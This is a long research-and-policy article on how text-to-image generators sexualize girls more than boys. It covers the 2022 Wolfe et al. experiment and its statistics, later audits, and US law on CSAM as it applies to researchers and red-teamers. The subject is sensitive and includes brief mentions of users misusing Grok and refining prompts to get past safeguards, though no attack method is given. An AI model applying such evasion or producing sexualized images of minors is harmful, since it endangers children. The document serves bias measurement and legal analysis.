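# Measuring the sexualization of girls in text-to-image outputs, and what the law allows

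## Sexualization, age cues and how image generators work

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Studies and incident reports have found that these models sexualize girls more often than boys, sometimes when the user asked for nothing sexual. Researchers can measure most biases by counting. For example, to learn whether a model draws surgeons as men, a researcher generates a few hundred images of surgeons and counts how many show men.

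Suppose a researcher wants the same kind of figure for girls. She writes a plain prompt that gives little more than a girl's age, generates a hundred images, and plans to count the sexualized ones. If some of them are sexually explicit, she may have produced child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and now possess it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, writes in CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem* (2026) that producing or possessing such material is a serious crime in the United States, with no exception for research or testing. The researcher cannot check beforehand whether her images will be illegal, because she is generating them to find out how often they are sexualized.

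*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind, in which two generators sexualized girls far more often than boys. Software sorted the images, and the team did not look at any that came from prompts naming an age under 18, although it still generated them.

### From prompt to image

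Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released generators. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, describe its three building blocks: a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder. They work in this order:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a set of numbers that stands in for the prompt's meaning.
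2. The program draws random noise from a standard normal distribution.
3. The denoising network starts from the noise and removes it little by little, with the text embedding steering each step, until a compressed picture remains.
4. The autoencoder expands the compressed picture into pixels.

A model M takes a prompt p and random noise z and produces an image x = M(p, z). The same prompt with fresh noise gives a different image, so a claim such as "this prompt returns sexualized images 2% of the time" describes the results of many draws of z. If r is the chance of such an image on one draw, the chance of at least one in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 2%, someone who makes 50 images has about a 64% chance of getting at least one. A handful of trials can therefore miss the problem, while a user who doesn't want sexualized images of children may still get one before long.

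The filters around a model also affect which images reach the user. Stable Diffusion has a filter that returns a black image when it detects likely sexual content, and OpenAI added a text-input filter to its generator DALL-E 2. Wolfe and colleagues excluded the DALL-E models from their experiment because they contained bias corrections the researchers could not see. Researchers therefore have to state whether their rate of sexualized images describes the model alone or the model with its filters, and how they handled the black images.

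The text encoder in the early Stable Diffusion models comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same numerical space. For an image vector u and a caption vector v, training works on the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

pushing it up for each image and its own caption and down for that image and every other caption in the batch. Nobody supplies a definition of any word. What CLIP ends up with for "girl" is a summary of the pictures and phrases that web pages put next to that word.

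Web pages also use "girl" for grown women. Creţu and colleagues, who compiled lists of words for finding children in captions, classed "girl", "baby" and "teen" among the terms that also have meanings unrelated to minors. Some of the pictures of adults are pornographic. Wolfe and colleagues cite an audit that found pornographic images and misogynistic text in LAION-400M, a public dataset built to match CLIP's in scale. A reasonable guess is that the double use of "girl" carries sexual associations from adult women over to children, but neither team tested this directly.

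Such an association can reach the picture through the text encoder or the denoising network. Developers usually take CLIP's text encoder ready-made and freeze it, then train the denoising network on captioned web images. For Stable Diffusion, these came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The encoder may place a harmless prompt near sexual language. Alternatively, the encoder may work normally, but the denoising network may have learned from its captioned images to produce sexual pictures from the prompt's embedding. Counting sexualized images in Stable Diffusion's output cannot show which component the association came from.

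The other generator in the 2022 experiment, VQGAN-CLIP, is more informative on this point. CLIP scores how well a picture fits the prompt, and the program alters the picture to raise the score. The part that draws the picture was trained on ImageNet, a collection of images sorted by dictionary category, and not on web captions. If a prompt with a girl's age produces sexual content, the link between the words and the content therefore comes almost entirely from CLIP. VQGAN-CLIP also sexualized girls much more often than boys. CLIP alone thus seems to be enough to produce this difference, though the result does not show that CLIP is the main cause in Stable Diffusion.

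Stable Diffusion 2 uses a different text encoder from earlier versions, and Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the older type of denoising network with a transformer. A rate measured on 2022 models may not hold for newer generators, so each needs its own measurement.

### Combining two things the model saw apart

An image generator can produce sexual images of children even if its training data contained none, because it can combine things it learned separately. It can produce a giraffe in a raincoat, for example, even if no photograph of one exists. The denoising network has learned what giraffes look like from one set of images and what raincoats look like from another, and the text embedding specifies both. In the same way, as Pfefferkorn explains in her CNA commentary, a model that has seen adult pornography and innocuous pictures of children can combine the two.

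Developers can remove known abuse images from training data by hash matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with a list of known illegal files. The remaining data may still contain both images of children and adult sexual content, and Creţu and colleagues point out that a developer has to remove at least one of the two to prevent a model from combining them. Child-safety groups, including Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend removing children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these recommendations.

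In practice, filtering doesn't fully remove either sexual content or images of children from training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that scored high for sexual content, but later work showed that the models could still generate explicit pictures. In tests by Creţu and colleagues, the best automated detector caught 93.9% of the images that showed a child. In a dataset of billions of images, it would miss millions of images of children.

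Image generators can combine concepts, so they can produce a sexual image of a child even without abuse imagery in their training data. This ability alone does not explain why such an image appears when the prompt is not sexual. In that case, the sexual content must come from something other than the user's words, most likely the associations in web captions.

### What counts as sexualization, and from what age

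The vocabulary comes from psychology. *Objectification Theory* (Fredrickson and Roberts, 1997) offers a framework for understanding how living in a culture that sexually objectifies the female body affects girls and women. Sexual objectification means treating a person as a body or a set of body parts and disregarding her thoughts and emotions. Fredrickson and Roberts argue that girls and women learn to look at themselves as an observer would, which psychologists call self-objectification.

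Sexualization is the wider term. The American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on the Sexualization of Girls* (2007) gives four conditions, any one of which is sufficient:

- a person's worth rests on sexual appeal or behavior and nothing else;
- others hold the person to a standard on which being attractive means being sexy;
- others objectify the person sexually, as something to use and not someone who decides and acts;
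- someone imposes sexuality on the person inappropriately.

The task force considered the fourth especially relevant to children. It placed sexualization on a continuum from looking at someone in a sexual way to trafficking and abuse. The definition does not require nudity. One of the task force's examples is a girls' soccer team whose coach or local newspaper emphasizes the players' sex appeal to draw fans.

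A single picture can hardly show the first two conditions, which are about how people judge someone over time. The last two are easier to score from an image. A synthetic girl has chosen nothing, so any sexual presentation of her is imposed. If the user asked for a sexual picture, the user imposed it, so research on image generators uses "sexualization" more narrowly, to mean presenting a person in a sexual way that the user did not request. The psychologists' definition does not depend on what was requested, so the word has different meanings in the two literatures.

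Some evidence suggests that non-explicit pictures affect how people see children. *Sexualised girls are seen as less intelligent and less worthy of help*, an article in The Conversation, describes an experiment its researchers ran in which participants saw images of women and prepubescent girls in either everyday clothes or swimwear. Participants credited the girls in swimwear with less mental capacity and gave them less moral consideration than girls in everyday clothes. The reduction was about the same as for adult women. A study that counted only explicit images would miss this effect.

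Salerno-Ferraro, Erentzen and Schuller (2026), in *Women's Early Experiences with Online Stranger Sexual Harassment*, asked women at a Canadian university how old they were when a male stranger first gave them unwanted sexual attention online. The average age was 15.14 years. Of the 324 women who gave an age, 44 had been 12 or younger and another 80 had been 13 or 14. These are memories from students at one university and cover only strangers online, so they do not give a first age for sexualization in general. *Study protocol for PRISE*, the plan for a long-term study of sexual harassment, says that harassment by peers usually starts in the passage from childhood to adolescence and that research on ages 10 to 12 is still at an early stage. Tiggemann and Slater (2015), in *The Role of Self-Objectification in the Mental Health of Early Adolescent Girls*, measured self-objectification in 204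 girls with a mean age of 11.6.

The evidence suggests that self-objectification begins in early adolescence, with a minority of girls reporting it sooner. That evidence is limited, and the American Psychological Association acknowledged that much of the research it reviewed was on women of college age and older. In their experiment on image generators, Wolfe and colleagues started their prompts at age 12 because of findings about self-objectification at around that age, so they did not test prompts about younger children.

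### The age in the prompt and the age in the picture

An age cue is anything in a prompt or an image that indicates how old a person is, such as a number, the word "toddler", a school uniform or the proportions of a face. Apparent age is the age that viewers or software assign to the person in the image, and it is the only age that can be measured for a synthetic person.

The age cue in a prompt does not determine how old the person in the image looks. Creţu and colleagues trained some models on full datasets and others on the same data with most images of children removed, then asked both for children in a harmless setting. Human raters judged the children from the filtered models to be at least six years older. The best detector that read only captions found just 59% of the child images in one dataset and 68% in another, so many pictures of children have captions that indicate their age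 poorly or not at all.

Suppose a prompt specifies a young teenager and the model returns a sexualized figure whom most viewers take for 25. The image counts as a sexualized girl if researchers classify it by the age in the prompt, but as an adult if they classify it by apparent age. The first method measures what people get when they ask for a girl, and the second measures what viewers see. The rating of sexualization also depends partly on apparent age, since, according to the psychologists' report, what is inappropriate for a six-year-old may be fine for a girl in high school.

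### Bias, misuse and illegality

Reports on this subject often run together three quantities that need different measurements.

The first is bias, or how often the model sexualizes a girl when the prompt has no sexual content. The measure is the share of images returned for such prompts that are sexualized, preferably reported with the same share for boys.

Misuse occurs when people deliberately try to get a sexual image. The useful measure is how often they succeed, or how much work it takes. Creţu and colleagues, who study misuse, define difficulty as the number of attempts a person needs before success becomes likely. A model can do badly on misuse and well on its default output, or the reverse. For example, a strict filter on sexual words in prompts would reduce misuse but wouldn't change the model's default output, because the prompts that reveal that default contain no such words.

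Whether an image is illegal depends on the image itself, what someone did with it, and the law of the country in question. The US definition that Creţu and colleagues cite requires sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18. They note that the legal status of fictional depictions varies around the world, and that lawyers still dispute the status of some synthetic images.

| The user asked for | The system returned | Sexualized by default (bias) | Sexualized on request (misuse) | Illegal |
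|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl, nothing sexual | An ordinary portrait | No | No | No |
| A girl, nothing sexual | A non-explicit image that raters class as sexualized | Yes | No | Usually not |
| A girl, nothing sexual | A sexually explicit image | Yes | No | In many countries |
| A sexual image of a girl | A non-explicit image that raters class as sexualized | No | Yes | Depends on the country and the image |

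The second row is the easiest to overlook in a report. An image in that row counts fully toward the bias rate but ordinarily adds nothing to a count of illegal images. Calling the bias rate "the share of CSAM" therefore overstates that share, perhaps greatly, and finding no illegal images doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

The Grok affair mixed all three. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok, and users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. This was misuse because users asked for these images, so it doesn't show how often Grok produces such images from a plain prompt. Regulators in several countries began investigating whether the law had been broken, though Pfefferkorn conceded in her CNA commentary that many of the images might not be illegal.

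## Comparing prompts that name a girl with prompts that name a boy

Wolfe and colleagues posted the most direct comparison of girls and boys in December 2022 and presented it in 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. It is the last of four experiments in their paper. The other three test for sexual objectification of adult women in CLIP and in a captioning program built on it.

### How the experiment worked

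Each prompt gave an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy", with nothing about clothing, pose or setting. The team ran these prompts through VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and made 100 images for each combination of age, gender and generator, or 2,800 in all. At any one age, the two prompts differ only in the word "girl" or "boy", so a difference in the results should come from that word, provided the scoring treats pictures of girls and boys alike.

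An open-source NSFW classifier sorted the images into five categories: pornographic, sexy, hentai (pornographic artwork), neutral and drawing. The team counted an image as sexualized if the classifier put it in any of the first three. The published percentages combine those three, so a reader cannot use them to tell how many of the images were pornographic rather than "sexy", or to estimate how many were illegal.

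Two of the researchers checked the classifier by hand only on images from prompts naming an 18-year-old, because nobody looked at the images from prompts naming a minor. The team withheld source code that could generate pornographic images of minors and released only code and data without sensitive content. As a result of these precautions, outsiders cannot rescore the same images with a better classifier.

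The team didn't look at the images, but it still generated them, and 2,400 of the 2,800 came from prompts naming a minor. A computer had to create each file and hold it at least long enough for the classifier to read it. If a law forbids making or possessing certain images, it isn't obvious that not looking at them helps. The answer depends on how each country defines making, possession and knowledge, and on what the images showed, which nobody knows.

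### The rates for girls and boys

The classifier marked 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's images as sexualized when the prompt named a 17-year-old girl, the highest rate for either generator. Stable Diffusion's highest rate was 42%, for girls aged 14 and 18. For boys, the rate was at most 9% at every age with both generators. The revised paper's abstract gives 73% as the maximum across the two generators, and some summaries wrongly report that each one reached it.

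These figures are hard to compare because each is a maximum, and the highest of 14 noisy rates tends to be a little too high, for girls and boys alike. But no rate for boys exceeded 9%, so the gap between girls and boys must have been at least 64 percentage points at age 17 with VQGAN-CLIP, and at least 33 points at the two ages where Stable Diffusion's rate for girls was highest.

With 100 images per condition, chance could have moved each rate by several points. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, is

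(p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of images and k is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 73 of 100 it runs from about 64% to 81%, and for 9 of 100 from about 5% to 16%. The intervals are nowhere near each other, so luck in the random draws does not explain the difference.

The intervals cover only the variation from running the same prompt through the same generator again with fresh noise. The team tried only one wording, and another might give a different rate. The intervals don't account for that, or for errors by the classifier.

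Stable Diffusion's 42% is also uncertain because the paper does not make clear how images blacked out by the built-in filter were counted. If they counted as sexualized, the 42% includes any images the filter blocked by mistake. If they counted as neutral, the model may have produced sexualized images more than 42% of the time.

Wolfe and colleagues note that VQGAN-CLIP's rate rose through the teenage years, and they connect this to research on how people objectify girls as they grow up. The rise is probably not a coincidence, but Stable Diffusion showed no such trend, and VQGAN-CLIP's own rate fell at 18. The gap between girls and boys is better supported because it appeared in both generators.

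### What two human raters found at age 18

If a classifier tends to mistake ordinary pictures of women for sexual ones, girls will score higher than boys even when the generator sexualizes both equally. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence of this error in NSFW classifiers.

 The two researchers who rated images by hand were testing for it.

The annotators labeled each of the 200 images that VQGAN-CLIP had made for age 18 as sexualized or not. Half of the images came from the "girl" prompt and half from the "boy" prompt. The annotators worked independently and finished before they saw the classifier's results.

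| Who scored | "Girl" prompt | "Boy" prompt | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 47% | 3% | 44 | 15.7 |
| First rater | 75% | 9% | 66 | 8.3 |
| Second rater | 88% | 12% | 76 | 7.3 |
| Average of the two raters | 81.5% | 10.5% | 71 | 7.8 |

The gap is 44 points by the classifier's count and 71 by the raters' average. The ratio, however, is about 16 by the classifier's count and only about 8 by the raters' average. Someone who wants a dramatic number could therefore pick the raters' gap or the classifier's ratio, and either would be correct for the same 200 images.

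The ratio is less reliable than the gap because its denominator is only three sexualized images of boys. The 95% interval for the classifier's ratio runs from about 5 to 49, so a true ratio of 8 is plausible. The interval for the classifier's gap is much narrower, at roughly 33 to 54 percentage points. A study with few sexualized images of boys should report the gap first and give the ratio only with its interval.

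The team measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when raters score the same images alike. It was 0.86 for the two humans and the classifier together, 0.79 for the first rater with the classifier, and 0.73 for the second rater with the classifier. Alpha alone is weak reassurance, because the second rater found nearly twice as many sexualized images of women as the classifier did, despite a seemingly acceptable alpha of 0.73.

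Combined with the totals, though, the alphas reveal which way the classifier erred. For two raters who give yes-or-no labels,

α = 4c / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

where v is p(1 − p) for each rater's overall share of yes labels, and c is the share of images that both flagged minus the product of their two shares. The classifier flagged 50 of the 200 images and the second rater flagged 100. If all 50 were among the 100, then c is 0.125 and alpha comes to 0.73, which is the value the team reported. The same calculation for the first rater implies that she or he also flagged about 49 of the classifier's 50.

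Judged by the human labels, the classifier raised almost no false alarms on these images, and nearly all its mistakes were misses. For VQGAN-CLIP at age 18, this is fairly good evidence that the classifier did not create the gap, which was larger in the human labels than in the classifier's.

Part of the gap between 47% and 81.5% probably comes from a difference in definition, so some of the misses may not be mistakes. The classifier's documentation describes its "sexy" category as sexually explicit, while the researchers also counted images that were merely suggestive. The raters also belonged to the research team and could usually see whether a picture showed a man or a woman, so their expectations may have affected borderline cases. Outside raters would have made the check stronger.

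Nobody made a similar check for Stable Diffusion. Its 42% rests on the classifier alone.

### The unexplained drop from 17 to 18

With VQGAN-CLIP, the classifier's rate for girls fell from 73% at age 17 to 47% at age 18. Chance is unlikely to explain this 26-point drop, which has a 95% interval of about 13 to 39 points.

The generator may have returned fewer sexualized images when the prompt named an adult. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the ages 16 and 17 may have particularly sexual connotations in CLIP. Alternatively, the generator may have behaved much the same at 17 and 18, with the classifier missing more sexualized images at 18. In support of this second explanation, the team notes that the human ratings at 18, 75% and 88%, are close to the classifier's rate at 17.

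The numbers give some support to the second explanation. At age 18, the classifier caught about 63% of the images that the first rater called sexualized and about 53% of those that the second rater did. A classifier that catches 63% and raises no false alarms can flag at most 63% of images, even if every image is sexualized. At age 17 it flagged 73%, so it must have either caught a larger share of sexualized images than at 18 or raised false alarms that it did not raise at 18. The samples are small, so chance could explain some of this, but the classifier's accuracy seems to have changed between the two stated ages.

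Researchers can lawfully look at images of adults to measure the classifier's error rate, but using that rate to correct the scores for younger ages could give badly wrong results at 12 if accuracy shifts between 17 and 18. The team says it cannot explain the drop definitively without examining the images for the younger ages. The experiment stopped at 18. Human ratings at 19, 20 and 21 would at least show whether the classifier's accuracy varies from one adult age to the next.

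No one measured how old the people in the images looked, so the results don't show how many images a viewer would have thought depicted a child. Viewers might not have agreed on an age anyway, because many of the VQGAN-CLIP images were cartoonish or distorted, including the faces.

### Whether the result holds for current models

Both generators are now obsolete. A search of recent preprints found none that repeated the girl–boy comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026, though companies may have done so privately. The closest published work either studies adults or measures something else.

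Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. They made 13,200 images each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, asking for front-facing photos of women and men of three races, with and without adjectives such as "intelligent" or "unhappy". They ran an NSFW detector from the same open-source project that the 2022 experiment used. It flagged images of women more often than images of men with both models. The developers of both models had filtered sexual content out of the training data, so filtering evidently did not remove the difference.

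The detector had no human check this time, and Doh and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors tend to flag women more than men, an error that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* also describes. The near absence of false alarms in 2022 does not carry over to the newer models, which make very different pictures. Still, the team inspected the pictures visually and, like the detector, also found that women appeared with more exposed skin than men, whatever the adjective, with both the older and the newer model.

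*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) reports that participants gave images of women from neutral prompts significantly lower NSFW ratings than images of women from negatively worded prompts, or images of men from positively or negatively worded prompts. The comparisons with men change both the gender and the wording, so they do not isolate the effect of gender. But the results count against assuming that every recent model sexualizes women by default.

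*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) measured bias in 8,000 images of occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion, and found no steady decline from one generation to the next. SDXL, one of the most widely used versions, was more skewed toward men than both the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The result only shows that a later release date is not evidence of a fairer model. Drawing too many male scientists is a different fault from sexualizing girls, and one can change without the other.

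Newer systems also have a way of acquiring the gap that has little to do with web captions. Developers now often use reward models, programs that score images for quality or for how much people would like them, to tune a generator or choose among its outputs. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens when a generator chases such a score. They kept the model M fixed and, for each prompt p, searched for the noise z that maximizes

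R(M(p, z), p),

where R is the reward model's score. The prompts were innocuous, such as a person of a stated race and gender holding a cellphone. With PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between pairs of images, the share of images that a classifier marked as NSFW rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects.

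A generator that treated women and men alike could therefore start to treat them differently in the last stage of its development. It is unclear how often this happens in commercial products. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized each image directly and left other uses of reward models to future work, and their prompts did not concern children. But their finding means that cleaning up the training captions may not be enough, so developers should measure the gap again after tuning.

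Large audits of recent models mostly count who appears in the images. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 3.2 million images with five open models and measured how often a prompt about "a person" produced a woman or a man. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) audited two closed models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, for gender and skin tone. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used prompts that named girls aged 10, 14 and 18, but it compared Black girls with White girls and included no boys.

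### What a repetition would have to change

A repetition should use more than one wording of each prompt, so that readers can see whether a result depends on a particular wording. Girrbach and colleagues wrote five variants of each prompt, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* also used five phrasings.

Refusals complicate the comparison for closed models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites work by Balestri showing that ChatGPT-4o moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content, with similar asymmetries in image generation. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests for a girl and 10 of 100 requests for a boy, and that 6 of the girls' images and 3 of the boys' are sexualized. The rates are 6% and 3% per request, but 10% and 3.3% per image returned. The girls' rate is therefore twice the boys' by the first measure and three times by the second,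 so a study has to publish the refusals along with the rates.

Sample size is harder to fix. A few dozen images per group would have been enough to detect a gap as wide as the one in 2022. But if a current model sexualizes girls in 2% of images and boys in 0.5%, a study needs about 860 images per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding no sexualized images in a sample of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

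For most kinds of bias, researchers can detect a small gap by generating more images, which costs little. Here, the 860 images for girls would include about 17 sexualized ones, any of which could be illegal. As a model sexualizes girls less often, a researcher has to request more images of girls to show that a gap remains.

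## What United States law lets a tester make, keep and score

United States law generally lets a tester make, keep and score pictures of synthetic girls that are sexualized but not explicit. If one turns out to be explicit, she may have committed a federal crime.

Federal statutes still use the older term "child pornography" for CSAM. Section 2256 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines the term, and section 2252A punishes possession and distribution. Section 1466A covers obscene pictures of minors, including minors who do not exist.

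### Which images meet the federal definition

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, which is section 2256, a picture of "sexually explicit conduct" is child pornography in any of three cases:

- its production involved a real minor engaging in that conduct;
- it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a real minor;
- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

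A minor is anyone under 18. For images made from a plain text prompt, the legal question will usually be whether they are "indistinguishable", meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image shows an actual minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. This test excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Many of the images VQGAN-CLIP produced in 2022 were too distorted to pass for photographs. Images from current models often could pass, so testers face more legal risk than in 2022, even if generators sexualize girls no more often.

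An ordinary viewer sees only the picture, so apparent age matters more than the age in the prompt. A prompt for a 19-year-old can return someone who looks 15, so prompting for young adults reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

An identifiable minor is a real person whom others could recognize by face, likeness or a distinguishing feature. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is. If someone edits a real child's photograph into an explicit image, as some users tried to do with Grok, the result falls under this part of the definition.

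"Sexually explicit conduct" covers sexual acts, actual or simulated, and "lascivious exhibition" of the genital area. In 2003, Congress added a narrower definition for computer-generated images that don't involve an identifiable child. It requires the depiction to be either "graphic", meaning that a viewer can see some part of the genitals or pubic area, or a lascivious simulation.

Much of what researchers count as sexualization falls outside both versions. A clothed figure that the classifier in the 2022 experiment labeled "sexy" would not usually meet the federal definition, and neither would ordinary swimwear pictures like those in the experiment described in The Conversation.

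This boundary is uncertain because the Code does not define "lascivious." Many federal courts use a list of factors from *United States v. Dost* (1986), which include the setting, the pose, the clothing and whether the picture seems designed to arouse the viewer. In a 1994 declaration, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, Congress stated that "exhibition" was not limited to nudity, or to pictures in which the outline of the body shows through clothing. That was nine years before the separate test for computer-generated images, so it is unclear how far the declaration applies to them.

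Raters who score sexualization look at pose, clothing and setting, much as the courts do. An image that scores highest on every item is therefore the most likely to be illegal, and the score sheet would be evidence that the team had noticed those features.

### How the offences apply to each step of a study

Section 2252A prohibits producing child pornography only when the image is an altered depiction of an identifiable minor and the producer intends to distribute it. But a tester who generates an illegal image also possesses it, and section 2252A prohibits possession. Section 1466A prohibits production itself if the image is obscene.

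The table assumes that the image meets the relevant definition and that the tester acts knowingly, which both sections require.

| Step | Section 2252A: child pornography | Section 1466A: obscene depictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Attempt, if she intends to get an illegal image | Attempt, on the same condition |
| Generating | Possession, and arguably receipt if the image comes from an online service | Production |
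| Storing | Possession | Possession |
| Machine scoring | Possession | Possession |
| Human viewing | Possession, or access with intent to view | Possession |
| Sharing | Distribution | Distribution |

**Prompting.** Attempt generally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it. A tester who asks for an ordinary portrait of a girl doesn't intend to get an illegal image, even if the tester knows that some models return them. Red-teaming, or deliberately testing a model for harmful outputs, is harder to defend. A red-teamer may request an illegal image hoping that the filter will block it, but if the model produces it, she gets what she asked for, and it isn't clear that her good motive negates the intent to obtain the image.

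Section 2252A also makes it a crime to solicit certain material over the internet, including "purported" material, so the image need not exist. A prosecutor might try to apply the provision to a prompt sent to an online generator, though it is doubtful whether anyone can solicit something from a program.

**Generating.** Where the model runs may affect the sentence. For a first offence, receiving child pornography carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Possessing it carries no minimum and up to 10 years, or 20 if the image involves a prepubescent minor or one under 12. An image from a commercial service reaches the tester over the internet, so a prosecutor could argue that she received it. If she made the same image with an open model on her own computer, a possession charge would fit better under section 2252A.

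Federal law can still apply to a tester who runs a model offline. Congress usually needs a link to interstate commerce to punish conduct like this, but the link can be slight. In a recent prosecution over images from Stable Diffusion, the government planned to establish it by showing that the defendant's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the model from the internet.

**Storing and scoring.** A team that scores the images by software alone, as Wolfe and colleagues did when the prompt named a minor, has a better defense against a charge of accessing images "with intent to view". This helps less against a charge of possession, because someone can possess a file without opening it. The team could still argue that it did not know what any particular file showed. That argument is weaker if a classifier labeled the file "pornographic", since the label gives the team a reason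 to suspect what the file contains, and weaker still if the team then keeps it.

The definition of a visual depiction also includes stored data that a computer can turn into an image, so a tester probably gains no protection by saving only the compressed picture, before the autoencoder expands it into pixels.

Sending an image to an outside rater or another laboratory can count as distribution. Publishing the number of images in each category doesn't share any images, which is one reason for a study to release counts and keep the files out of its dataset.

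### Obscene images and reports from online services

Section 1466A depends on whether an image is obscene, which courts decide with the test from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, taken as a whole. A tester could argue that her images have scientific value as data, an argument that section 2252A does not allow. But she would be relying on a jury to accept that the study's value extends to the images.

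Section 1466A covers drawings and cartoons even though they can't be "indistinguishable" from photographs. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected a free-speech defence from a man who had sexually explicit anime images of minors on his computer. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction, arguing that the image involved no real or real-looking person. A generator that produces cartoonish output is therefore not automatically safer to test.

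Some explicit synthetic images may not be obscene. In the Moderated Content podcast episode *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn mentioned appeals court decisions suggesting that some computer-generated images of older-looking teenagers would fall outside the obscenity test. A tester whose prompts name 16- or 17-year-olds could not know in advance how a jury would judge a particular picture.

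Prosecutors have seldom used section 1466A. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024) searched a legal database and found 7,475 federal decisions citing section 2252A but only 138 citing section 1466A. She suggests that prosecutors prefer cases in which they do not have to prove obscenity. AI images may lead them to use section 1466A more often. The Justice Department (2026) reported that, after a trial that began in June 2026, a jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene images.

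An online service can also bring a tester to the attention of the police. Under section 2258A, "Reporting requirements of providers" (U.S. Code, 2022), online platforms must report CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the national system for such reports. A team that runs an open model on its own machines would probably not count as a provider. But the company behind a commercial generator or a cloud storage service usually would, so it might have to report the team.

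Pfefferkorn expects platforms to report synthetic and photographic material alike and leave the authorities to tell them apart. A report could therefore lead to a closed account or a police inquiry even if a court would find the image lawful. Red-teaming is especially likely to trigger a report. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that AI companies look for repeated probing and for prompts that users refine to get past safeguards, and that they include prompts and repeated attempts in reports to NCMEC. A company cannot easily tell a careful red-teamer from an offender from those records alone.

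### Two defences in the statute

Section 2252A offers a defence to a tester who possessed fewer than three illegal images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law enforcement agency. She loses the defence if she keeps a copy or lets anyone outside law enforcement see one, so she cannot ask a colleague to check the classifier's label. The defence covers possession and access with intent to view, but not receipt or distribution. Section 1466A has a similar provision for possession.

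Two images is a small allowance for a study that generates hundreds. If each image has a chance e of being illegal, the chance of at least three in n independent images is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ − ne(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)e²(1 − e)ⁿ⁻².

In a study with 860 images of girls, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 25% if one image in 500 is illegal, and over 99% if one in 100 is. The team does not know this rate before it starts, and the statute is unclear on whether images the team has already destroyed count toward the limit.

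The other defence looks better suited to synthetic images. A defendant can escape conviction for possession or receipt under section 2252A by proving that the image was "not produced using any actual minor or minors". She has to notify the court and the prosecution at least 14 days before trial and outline any expert evidence. The defence does not apply to images of identifiable minors or to charges under section 1466A, which does not require the child to exist.

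Proving it could be difficult, because generators are trained on photographs of real children. It is not settled whether training on a child's picture means "using" that child to produce an image. Pfefferkorn argues that the Constitution allows the government to punish people for a computer-generated image if the model's training data included actual abuse imagery. Her colleague David Thiel found such imagery in a major dataset used to train image generators. A tester rarely has full access to a commercial model's training data, so she may not be able to show what it contains.

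### Why protection for private possession does not cover a laboratory

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. But in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court allowed states to ban the distribution of sexual pictures of real children, whether or not they were obscene, because making them harms the child and circulating them adds to that harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban possessing such pictures, even at home.

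Congress extended the federal ban in 1996 to computer-generated images that "appeared to be" of minors. The Supreme Court struck down that wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because producing such an image need not involve a child. The Court rejected the government's four arguments that offenders would use virtual images to seduce children, that the images would encourage abuse, that a ban was necessary to suppress the market for real material, and that without a ban prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real.

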